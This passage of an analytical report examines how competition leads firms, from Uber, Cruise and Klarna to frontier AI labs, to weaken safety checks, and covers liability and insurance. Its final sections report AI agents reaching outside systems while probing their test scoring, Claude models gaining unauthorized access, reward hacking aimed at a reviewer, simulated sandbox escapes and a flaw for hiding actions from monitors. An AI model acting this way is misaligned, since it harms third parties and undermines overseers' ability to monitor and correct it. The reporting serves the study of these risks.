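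That left the operator as the main safeguard, and she was watching a video on her phone. The Safety Board named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had not properly assessed the risks or supervised its operators, and it had done too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works. A second operator could have noticed the phone, but might have been distracted too.

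Uber's commercial reason for removing the second operator is less clear. Uber said that employee's job had been to record data, not to watch the road. Using one employee per car saves labor, and Uber was competing with Waymo and others to develop a driverless taxi, but the Safety Board's findings concern how Uber managed safety and don't establish that competition led to the change.

Uber suspended its road tests after the crash, and Arizona's governor barred it from testing in the state. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two employees in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which had designed the checks, but the operator it had left to carry them out pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

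### Cruise and Waymo without a driver

Cruise, owned by General Motors, removed the driver from its taxis. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. General Motors had told investors to expect $1 billion in revenue from Cruise in 2025, so Cruise had a strong commercial reason to expand.

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver might not have avoided the impact, but would probably have checked where she was before moving the car again.

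California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise soon stopped its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise later admitted to giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

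Regulators held Cruise to account, which customers probably could not have done. A passenger could judge whether a ride was comfortable and cheap, but could not know how the car would behave with a person trapped under it, and the pedestrian was not a customer. After regulators intervened, the damage to Cruise's reputation and finances was far greater than its fines.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, also removed the driver, but gradually. It began running cars with nobody at the wheel in a small part of the Phoenix area in 2017 and opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020. In later cities, it usually tested with a person at the wheel first, then without one, before accepting paying customers. This gave it a chance to find problems while fewer people were exposed to them.

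In 2025, Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed study comparing 56.7 million miles of driverless Waymo travel with human driving. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo employees led the research, and comparisons like this depend on how completely people report their own crashes. But with differences this large, it is implausible that removing the driver made the roads more dangerous.

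The study can't show much about deaths. Americans suffer roughly 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause fewer than one death on average over the distance Waymo covered. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses.

Despite its caution, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week by spring 2025, and investors valued it at $126 billion in early 2026. Its gradual approach needed a rich parent company that could wait many years for revenue. A smaller company with only a year's money left might have expanded sooner, even if it expected to lose money from an accident.

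### Klarna's AI assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. After a month, Klarna said the assistant handled two-thirds of its customer service chats and did as much work as 700 full-time staff. It expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year, or about $57,000 for each position replaced. Outside companies had done much of Klarna's customer service work, so not all of these positions were held by Klarna employees.

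Klarna reported that in the AI assistant's first month, customers resolved their problems in less than two minutes, compared with 11 minutes before, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. It also reported that customer satisfaction was about the same as with human staff. These were Klarna's own figures, and a shorter resolution time doesn't guarantee that the customer got a good answer.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight, which had lowered quality. He said it was hiring people again and that he wanted customers always to have the option of speaking to a person. Klarna automated to save money, then decided that poor service could harm its brand, which is unusually direct evidence of both the incentive to automate and a restraint on it.

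But Klarna didn't return to its old system. In November 2025, it said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved it $60 million. It had kept human help for customers who wanted it but continued to automate routine questions, so its correction was much smaller than headlines about rehiring might suggest. It is hard to say how much customers suffered, because Klarna never published a full comparison of quality.

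### Who bears the harm and who notices it

The cases differ in who bore the direct harm and who made the firm change its behavior.

| Case | Who bore most of the direct harm | What led to more caution |
|---|---|---|
| Naked access to exchanges | Brokers, and potentially other traders | An SEC rule |
| Knight Capital | Knight and its shareholders | The trading loss, followed by an SEC order |
| Zillow Offers | Zillow and its shareholders | Zillow's own losses |
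| Uber's test cars | A pedestrian | Uber's suspension of its tests and Arizona's ban |
| Cruise | A pedestrian | The loss of its California permits |
| Klarna | Customers who received poor service | Concern about quality and the brand |

Zillow and Klarna changed course because their mistakes lost them money or they feared losing customers. Uber and Cruise endangered people who weren't their customers, and public authorities had to step in. These cases fit the basic condition for keeping a check, which is that a firm responds to its own share of the loss. Knight fits less well, since it faced an enormous loss and still didn't pay for cheap checks, because it hadn't considered how the loss might happen.

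Six cases can't show how often any of this occurs. Investigators study disasters, while a firm that drops a safety check and has no accident usually leaves no public record. If 50 brokers had stopped using a second technician and only Knight had suffered a disaster, the other 49 would seem to have sensibly saved a little money. The Chicago Fed interviews are valuable because they covered firms' normal practices, including at firms that had never had a runaway program. But they relied on what a small number of firms were willing to tell a central bank.

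The evidence about motives is also uneven. Most of the trading firms said they reduced checks for speed, and Klarna's chief executive admitted to putting too much weight on cost. The claim that competition led Zillow to raise its offers is mostly an allegation that no court has yet tested. For Uber and Cruise, the motive is an inference from their business plans.

Most of these systems were also much simpler than today's AI agents. Knight's software followed fixed instructions and had no proxy to maximize, so its failure came from giving a faulty program too much freedom to act. A modern agent might have read the 97 warning emails and stopped trading. It might also have found a way around a position limit that kept it from finishing its task, which Knight's software could not have done.

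## Liability, insurance and legal duties to supervise

The pedestrians in the Uber and Cruise crashes weren't customers, so fear of losing their business gave neither company a reason to protect them. Liability law can give companies that reason by making them pay for harm they do to outsiders. It can also protect customers. The payment company in the earlier example drops its reviewers when customers bear most of the loss from wrong transfers, but it would keep the reviewers if customers could recover the whole loss in court. Expecting to lose such cases may be enough to make the company keep them, even if no customer ever sues.

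Whether a firm pays for harm it causes depends on the legal rule. Strict liability makes it pay however careful it was, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it took less than reasonable care.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

Suppose an AI company has a 6% chance of causing a disaster that does $10 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would lower the chance to 5%. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $100 million, so it is worthwhile for society. But if the company has only $1 billion in assets, it can't pay more than that after a disaster. The precaution would reduce its expected payments by only $10 million, less than the $50 million cost, so under strict liability the company would skip it.

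Lawyers call someone who can't pay a court's award "judgment proof." The legal scholar Steven Shavell (1986) modeled how such people behave in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. In his model, a person with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Such people take too little care and take up risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

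The company in the example would need $5 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself. With $1 billion, it bears at most a tenth of the loss, however much it legally owes. A high market value may not solve the problem, because a disaster could wipe out much of the value that victims might claim. A firm can also put a risky product in a subsidiary that owns very little.

A negligence rule can do better. If a court would accept the $50 million precaution as reasonable care, a company that takes it owes nothing after a disaster. A company that skips it has a 6% chance of losing $1 billion, an expected cost of $60 million, so it pays the $50 million. But if the risk were 3% without the precaution and 2% with it, the expected cost of skipping it would be only $30 million, and the company would skip it.

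Shavell finds more generally that a negligence rule induces proper care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. This result depends on the assumption that precautions take effort but don't use up the firm's assets. A later paper, also called *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability induces more care than negligence when precautions cost money. Most AI precautions cost money, so the advantage of negligence in this example may not hold generally.

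Limited assets matter little for everyday mistakes. The payment company can afford to compensate a customer for one $10,000 transfer sent to the wrong account. But if a faulty model update misdirected 100,000 such transfers overnight, the harm would be $1 billion, and a company with $50 million in assets would bear 5% of it. Liability could therefore give the company good reason to review individual transfers but too little reason to prevent one error from affecting many at once.

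Shavell considers making other parties liable too, such as a parent company, which works if they have assets and can control the risk. Regulators can also require precautions directly if they know which ones to require. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose, though punishing them is costly for society.

### What insurance does to the incentive

Insurance could make a company pay for the whole expected harm in advance. At a fair price, $10 billion of cover against a 6% annual risk costs $600 million a year. If the company spends $50 million on a precaution that cuts the risk to 5%, and the insurer can verify the precaution and adjusts the premium, the premium falls by $100 million to $500 million.

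A company with $1 billion in assets has little reason to buy such a policy voluntarily. Without insurance, its expected payment is only $60 million, so nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that victims would otherwise bear. A government could require insurance, as most US states do for drivers.

But compulsory insurance can reduce the company's incentive to take precautions if the insurer can't observe them. The premium is then the same with or without the precaution, so a fully insured company gains nothing by paying for it. Without insurance, the company would spend up to $10 million to lower the risk by one percentage point. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion. The paper also discusses minimum asset requirements, which can keep out small firms whose activities would be worthwhile.

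An insurer can check whether an AI agent asks for approval before it sends money, but can't tell from an approval log whether a human read the requests. Shavell similarly distinguishes safety equipment, which an insurer can inspect fairly easily, from the behavior of the people who use it. Planting dangerous commands among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, would be one way to measure reviewers' attention, and the insurer could base the premium on how many they caught.

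Some insurers have responded to AI by limiting what they cover. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability cover. A firm with such an exclusion is still liable but has to pay from its own assets, which could make a wealthy firm more careful than it would be with a policy whose terms didn't depend on its precautions. If the firm is poorer, its victims may receive less compensation.

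Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%, the policy could cover the resulting claims, but it would not cover every wrong answer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own safety standard.

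Both approaches give a firm a reason to let an outsider test its system, but neither shows that a firm pays less because a person reviews its agent's work. A test before the policy starts also can't establish whether reviewers will still be attentive six months later.

Catalini and colleagues expect some firms to compete by guaranteeing the results of AI work, a business they call "Liability-as-a-Service." A firm that sells guarantees would have good reason to verify agents' output, since it pays for their mistakes. But like any other firm, it can't pay out more than its assets, so a firm with $1 billion could cover at most $1 billion of a $10 billion loss.

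### Blaming the machine

A firm might try to avoid liability by arguing that its AI system acted on its own. The best-known ruling on a similar argument involved Air Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. But Air Canada didn't allow applications after travel, and it refused a refund.

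In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission." The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's, though news reports often attribute it to Air Canada.

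The ruling is limited evidence of how much supervision the law requires. Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, but didn't say what would have been enough. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case doesn't show how a court would judge a firm that had tested its system or reviewed a sample of its answers. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind courts.

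Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm." The rule covers both the lab that trained an agent and the company that turned off its approval prompts.

The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes Krell, who wrote the bill, calling it "a simple but powerful guardrail." Its power is less clear than its simplicity, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which the defense it bars had succeeded. Plaintiffs must still prove every part of their claim, and a defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another company was partly to blame.

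The law therefore removes a weak defense but does not make supervision much more valuable to a firm. Its main benefit may come later, if agents become so independent that judges start to find the defense plausible.

### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), explicitly counts software as a product. It covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires.

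In deciding this, a court must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. Most Claude Code users have at some point turned off at least some of their approval prompts, so the maker of a similar agent could hardly claim that it didn't expect this, and it might have to make the agent reasonably safe without the prompts. A court could still reduce the compensation if the injured user had been careless.

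The directive also makes it easier to prove a case against a company whose technology is hard to understand. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, which gives it a reason to keep good records of how it tested and supervised its system.

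Several companies may be liable for the same harm, and any one of them may have to pay for all of it. If a small company builds a defective agent on a large lab's defective model and cannot pay, the victim can claim against the lab. This is one way to hold someone with enough assets liable, as Shavell recommends. But the lab is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the small company's product, for instance because the small company left out a safeguard the model needed.

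The directive covers only certain kinds of harm to people:

| Example | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An AI-controlled machine injures a passerby | Yes |
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| An agent deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data are for professional use |
| An agent sends a person's savings to the wrong account | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
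| A flattering chatbot makes a user less willing to apologize to a friend | No, unless it causes a medically recognized psychological injury |

Even the unwanted plane ticket in the cheesecake example from Shavit and colleagues would probably fall outside it, since the user lost only money. Other laws may cover some of these losses, and contracts cover many losses between businesses.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This could protect a developer whose model learned a new form of reward hacking. But the defense fails if existing knowledge could have revealed the defect, even if the developer never looked for it. Member states may remove this defense for some products. A developer that updates its model remains responsible for defects that the updates introduce.

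The biggest gap is for companies that use AI but don't make it. If the payment company buys an agent and uses it as intended, it isn't the manufacturer, even though it decides how many transfers a person reviews. Using the manufacturer's own setting to switch off approval prompts probably wouldn't change this. The company becomes liable as a manufacturer only if it builds the agent, sells it under its own name or makes a substantial change the manufacturer didn't foresee.

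The EU had planned another law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover liability for careless conduct involving AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal because it didn't expect governments to agree on it. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the withdrawal became official in October 2025, eight months after the Commission announced its intention to do so. Someone who wants to sue a company for supervising an agent badly must therefore rely mainly on national law, which varies by country.

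### A legal duty to supervise

Liability gives a firm a reason to supervise its AI systems but lets the firm choose how. Article 14 of the EU AI Act directly requires human oversight of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. This category includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, but it wouldn't include most coding agents.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

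A purely formal check shouldn't satisfy these requirements, because an employee who has ten seconds per decision and no authority to reject any of them can't provide effective oversight. But the articles don't require reviewers to catch a particular share of errors, even though measured catch rates would be better evidence of effective oversight than an organization chart. A firm could train its reviewers and give them a stop button, and they might still approve nearly everything. Whether that counts as effective oversight will depend on how regulators and courts interpret "effective".

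Article 14 also doesn't require a person to approve every action. For most systems, someone who monitors the work and can intervene may be enough. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties have not yet taken effect. The EU had planned to apply most of them from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported that a law that came into force in July postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until then, a firm that removes a check doesn't break Article 14. Once the duties apply, breaking them could also help an injured person win compensation, because under the Product Liability Directive courts presume that a product is defective if it violates safety rules meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

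### Audits as evidence of care

Courts may struggle to judge whether a developer supervised its system well enough, and an independent audit could help. California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, sets up a system for approving AI auditors. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as the first of its kind in the United States.

The audits are voluntary, like the commitments in the White House Accord. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the requirements for auditors. A company may pay its auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. This prevents one conflict of interest, though an auditor might still be lenient with a company it hopes to work for again.

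An earlier version of the law would have given companies more protection from liability. According to the Senate committee's analysis, a developer would have been presumed not liable for harm from a certified system unless the injured person rebutted that presumption. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over the harm.

The earlier version would have given companies a stronger reason to seek certification, but a weaker one to fix problems that the auditor missed. Suppose a company expects to pay $20 million for harm from its system, and certification would reduce this to $2 million. It would pay up to $18 million for the certificate, even if the audit prevented no harm. Once certified, it would save only $1 million by fixing a defect that caused half of the harm, compared with $10 million without the certificate. The final law keeps more of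 the incentive to fix defects, but companies that expect little benefit from an audit can skip it.

### Paying for the appearance of a check

The same problem can arise with human approval. If judges treat having a reviewer as reasonable care, a firm can save money by hiring reviewers who barely look. Suppose the payment company can choose between a two-minute review that catches 80% of wrong transfers and a ten-second approval that catches 5%. Without review, the expected harm is $10 per transfer.

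| Type of review | Cost of review | Harm that remains | Company's total cost if it pays for all harm | Company's total cost if any review counts as reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Ten seconds | $0.17 | $9.50 | $9.67 | $0.17 |
| None | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

A company that must pay for all the harm its AI system causes will choose a careful review of the system's work. If any review protects it from liability, it will choose a ten-second approval, which leaves its customers almost as badly off as no review. The company is then optimizing for having a reviewer, which is only a proxy for care. A court could prevent this by asking how many mistakes the reviewer caught, but it would need good evidence of that number.

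A court that required human approval could also discourage better checks. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked many more dangerous commands than its human testers refused, but a firm might still keep the human prompts for fear that a jury would blame it for removing them. Strict liability avoids this problem because the firm pays for harm whichever check it uses, so it has a reason to choose the most effective one.

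Shavit and colleagues hope that agreed best practices for agents will help courts decide how much care to expect from developers, deployers and users. Clear practices would make careless firms easier to identify, but they would also make it easier for firms to comply only on paper, unless the practices specify results as well as procedures.

Training decisions would be even harder for a court to judge. Experts disagree about whether dropping a KL penalty makes a model worse, so a victim would struggle to prove that a developer was negligent in dropping it. Under a rule based on defects, the court decides only whether the finished product was safe enough. The developer chooses the cheapest way to make it safe, such as a stronger KL penalty or better tests, and usually knows more about that choice than a judge does.

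### Harm that never reaches a court

Liability affects a firm only if people sue, or if the firm expects them to. Air Canada's mistake cost Moffatt C$650.88, and Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, a clear loss and the patience to pursue the claim for more than a year. If only one in 100 misled customers recovered the same amount, the airline would pay an average of about C$6.51 per misled customer. Spending C$20 to prevent each error would then be worthwhile for customers but not for the airline. Group lawsuits can help by combining many small claims, and the EU directive allows representatives to sue on behalf of several injured people.

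Some people harmed by an AI system never find out that it played a part. Someone who loses a friend after following a sycophantic assistant's advice may blame the friend, and neither of them could easily prove that less flattering advice would have saved the friendship. Disclosure rules can't help people who don't know they have a claim.

Harm is even harder to trace when it is spread across many systems. If dozens of coding agents leave similar security flaws in widely used software, an attacker may combine several of the flaws, and victims may be unable to tell which company's agent made the decisive mistake. Making each company liable for the whole loss helps only when victims can show that its product contributed.

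Delays in paying damages can also weaken the incentive liability creates. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $100 million payment due in ten years is equivalent to about $39 million today. A startup that expects to run out of money within two years may ignore it. The EU directive generally ends a manufacturer's liability ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

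For the largest harms, labs' limited assets add to these problems. In the race models, a disaster at one lab destroys the value of every lab, and it could also destroy the assets that victims would claim in a lawsuit. Liability for smaller accidents may still make a lab more careful about disasters if both have the same causes. If they don't, a lab could have an excellent record in court while risking a disaster whose damages it could never pay.

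## How frontier AI laboratories have acted under competition

Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models, compete closely for customers and could cause harms far larger than they could pay for. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI handed more of their research to AI agents. Both also paused some of their work after their models broke into other organizations' computers. Actions a lab takes at its own expense are better evidence of its incentives than its promises, but outsiders learn about these actions mostly from the labs themselves.

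### Handing research to AI agents

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic measured this on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research institute. At the "leads" level, the AI does most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. At the "collaborates" level just below it, the AI does large parts of the task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels, and none of it was fully autonomous.

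Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based its index on internal records such as Slack messages, and Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. The company was also about to go public, which gave it a reason to look advanced. The index is therefore better evidence that the share rose than of its exact size.

In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of the sample size and framing of a staff survey. METR then worked with Anthropic from August to October, with access to staff and unpublished results. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble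 el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic cited confidentiality in removing from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

Anthropic told investors in a share offering document that using Claude to build the next Claude speeds up development, "further strengthening our leadership position" (quoted in Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). At the prices customers pay, Anthropic's own use of Claude has been worth more than its monthly staff costs, excluding stock-based pay, since April. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the document to mean that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not automate its own development. The document is unusually direct evidence that competition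 encourages a lab to give its AI systems more autonomy, but it is also meant to sell shares, and a lab without rivals would still want faster research.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern," and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

People spend more time supervising agents as the agents do more research. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an internal Anthropic study in October found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. At that rate, a five-hour session would take one hour if the agent never had to wait. An idle agent costs little, but the delay gives a lab in a hurry a strong reason to ask for less human input.

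Reading all of Claude's output from interactive sessions could take some teams more than half the working week, according to iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). The share of junior staff among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between January 2025 and June 2026. This matches Catalini and colleagues' concern that automation removes the jobs in which future reviewers gain experience. But the company was growing and reorganizing at the same time, so the study can't show that AI caused the drop.

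Anthropic relies mostly on automated checks to fill the gap. About 30,000 agents work on its main internal platform at any time, and a monitor screens every action before it takes effect, much as Claude Code's new default does for customers. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person, Raj reports. If each took ten minutes to read, one employee could read those 50 in a day, but reading every flagged transcript would take more than 400 full-time employees. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August, but that rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions it missed.

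### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards that the company's models need as they become more dangerous. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

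In June, Anthropic defended its reasoning by arguing that a pause by one lab would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic therefore wants a verifiable way for labs in several countries to slow down together. The argument has some force but isn't conclusive, because a lone pause would still stop the risk from that lab's own models. Even in Gan's model, one lab's restraint slightly lowers the chance of catastrophe.

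A lab that promises to pause only if it has a large lead doesn't have to pause in a close race, when a pause is most needed. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long. If three labs are within weeks of each other, none of them has to pause. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, labs take the fewest precautions when they know they are close to each other.

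OpenAI's clause could spread one lab's mistake to others. If a developer underestimates how dangerous its model is and releases it with weak safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own rules in response. A third lab could then cite OpenAI's decision to justify relaxing its rules too, even if all three wanted to be careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to race after a violation helps prevent violations because both firms prefer pacing. OpenAI's clause could deter rivals in the same way only if they expected to lose something when OpenAI relaxed its rules.

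The two labs' next actions were hard to predict from these conditions. OpenAI made its requirements stricter in August, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its safety rules. Anthropic tightened its training in the spring, two months after dropping its pledge.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

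OpenAI traced the activity to an internal research model that it did not intend to release. Customers had never used this model, so they could not have noticed a problem and switched to another provider. Another company was the first to be harmed, while the agents were looking for information about their score with more freedom than OpenAI had meant to give them.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. A misconfigured outside test environment had given the models internet access, although they had been told they had none. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident involving Claude in its own tests.

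In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames both poor security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company was still investigating and had not established to what extent the models understood that the systems were real.

### What the labs paused

| Response | Trigger | Scope | Length | Known cost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
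| OpenAI's August training pause | The Hugging Face incident and signs of dangerous hacking ability in its next model, Astra | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Part of a security overhaul that brought "great cost and delays" | Training resumed with more monitoring |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned training run | The same | One reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | OpenAI gave no amount | OpenAI lifted the hold after smaller training runs and tests |
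| Anthropic's halted evaluations | The incidents in its own and the UK institute's tests | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones | Over by August 31 | Anthropic gave no amount | Tests resumed under stricter rules |
| Anthropic's paused training environments | The same | Higher-risk environments used to train unreleased models | Several weeks | Anthropic gave no amount | Most training resumed, but some environments were still off on August 31 |
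| OpenAI's September pause | A research model gained limited internet access | Training its most capable models, and running or testing them with tools | 11 days | OpenAI gave no amount | Training resumed on October 1 |
| The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests | A public release planned for October | No end date given | OpenAI gave no amount | Still on hold when the press reported it on September 28 |

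OpenAI later said that its August training pause did not halt all research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for work that could execute code or reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume, and moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first.

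Continuing to monitor may cost OpenAI more than the pauses. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work, so some training runs with tools went unmonitored. In August, it began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitoring system finds a likely serious breach and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work.

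OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company pays this on every monitored job, whereas its August and September pauses lasted 25 days in total and covered only part of its work.

OpenAI resumed training in October after agents had tried to break out of its secured systems and the company had repaired the weaknesses they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that training restarted "11 days" after the pause began.

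METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

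### Precautions before the July incidents

Anthropic also slowed some of its work before it knew of any of these break-ins. In February, it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing reward hacking. The model was leaving notes in its code for "the reviewer," even on tasks that had no reviewer, and adding disclaimers to score better on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier version and changed the training tasks.

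By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April, the company says, it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It found problems in more than 10% of them. Environments that needed fixing had to pass a new review before Anthropic could use them again.

Human checks also failed at Anthropic, where reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Like the software company that He and colleagues studied, Anthropic had automated production faster than it expanded careful review.

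Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused work on most new features. The teams had to meet strict conditions before returning to their previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic probably gave up more by doing this than by rolling back three days of training, since customers had to wait for the features.

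Anthropic later tested whether flawed environments cause dangerous behavior by training a model on 80 real environments that models had gamed or could game. In simulations, this model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems to get a better score. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave as badly. The result supports the company's view that cleaning up training prevented worse incidents, but training on only flawed environments exaggerates the effect of training on an ordinary mixture. Anthropic also suspects that flaws it failed to remove contributed to the July incidents.

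The risk that a model will attack other companies' systems gives a lab another selfish reason to limit reward hacking. Anthropic published this account after the July disclosures, when it badly needed to show that it took safety seriously. But if the account is accurate, public embarrassment can't be the only reason Anthropic slowed down.

### Calls for a shared slowdown

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim and promised to admit evaluators too.

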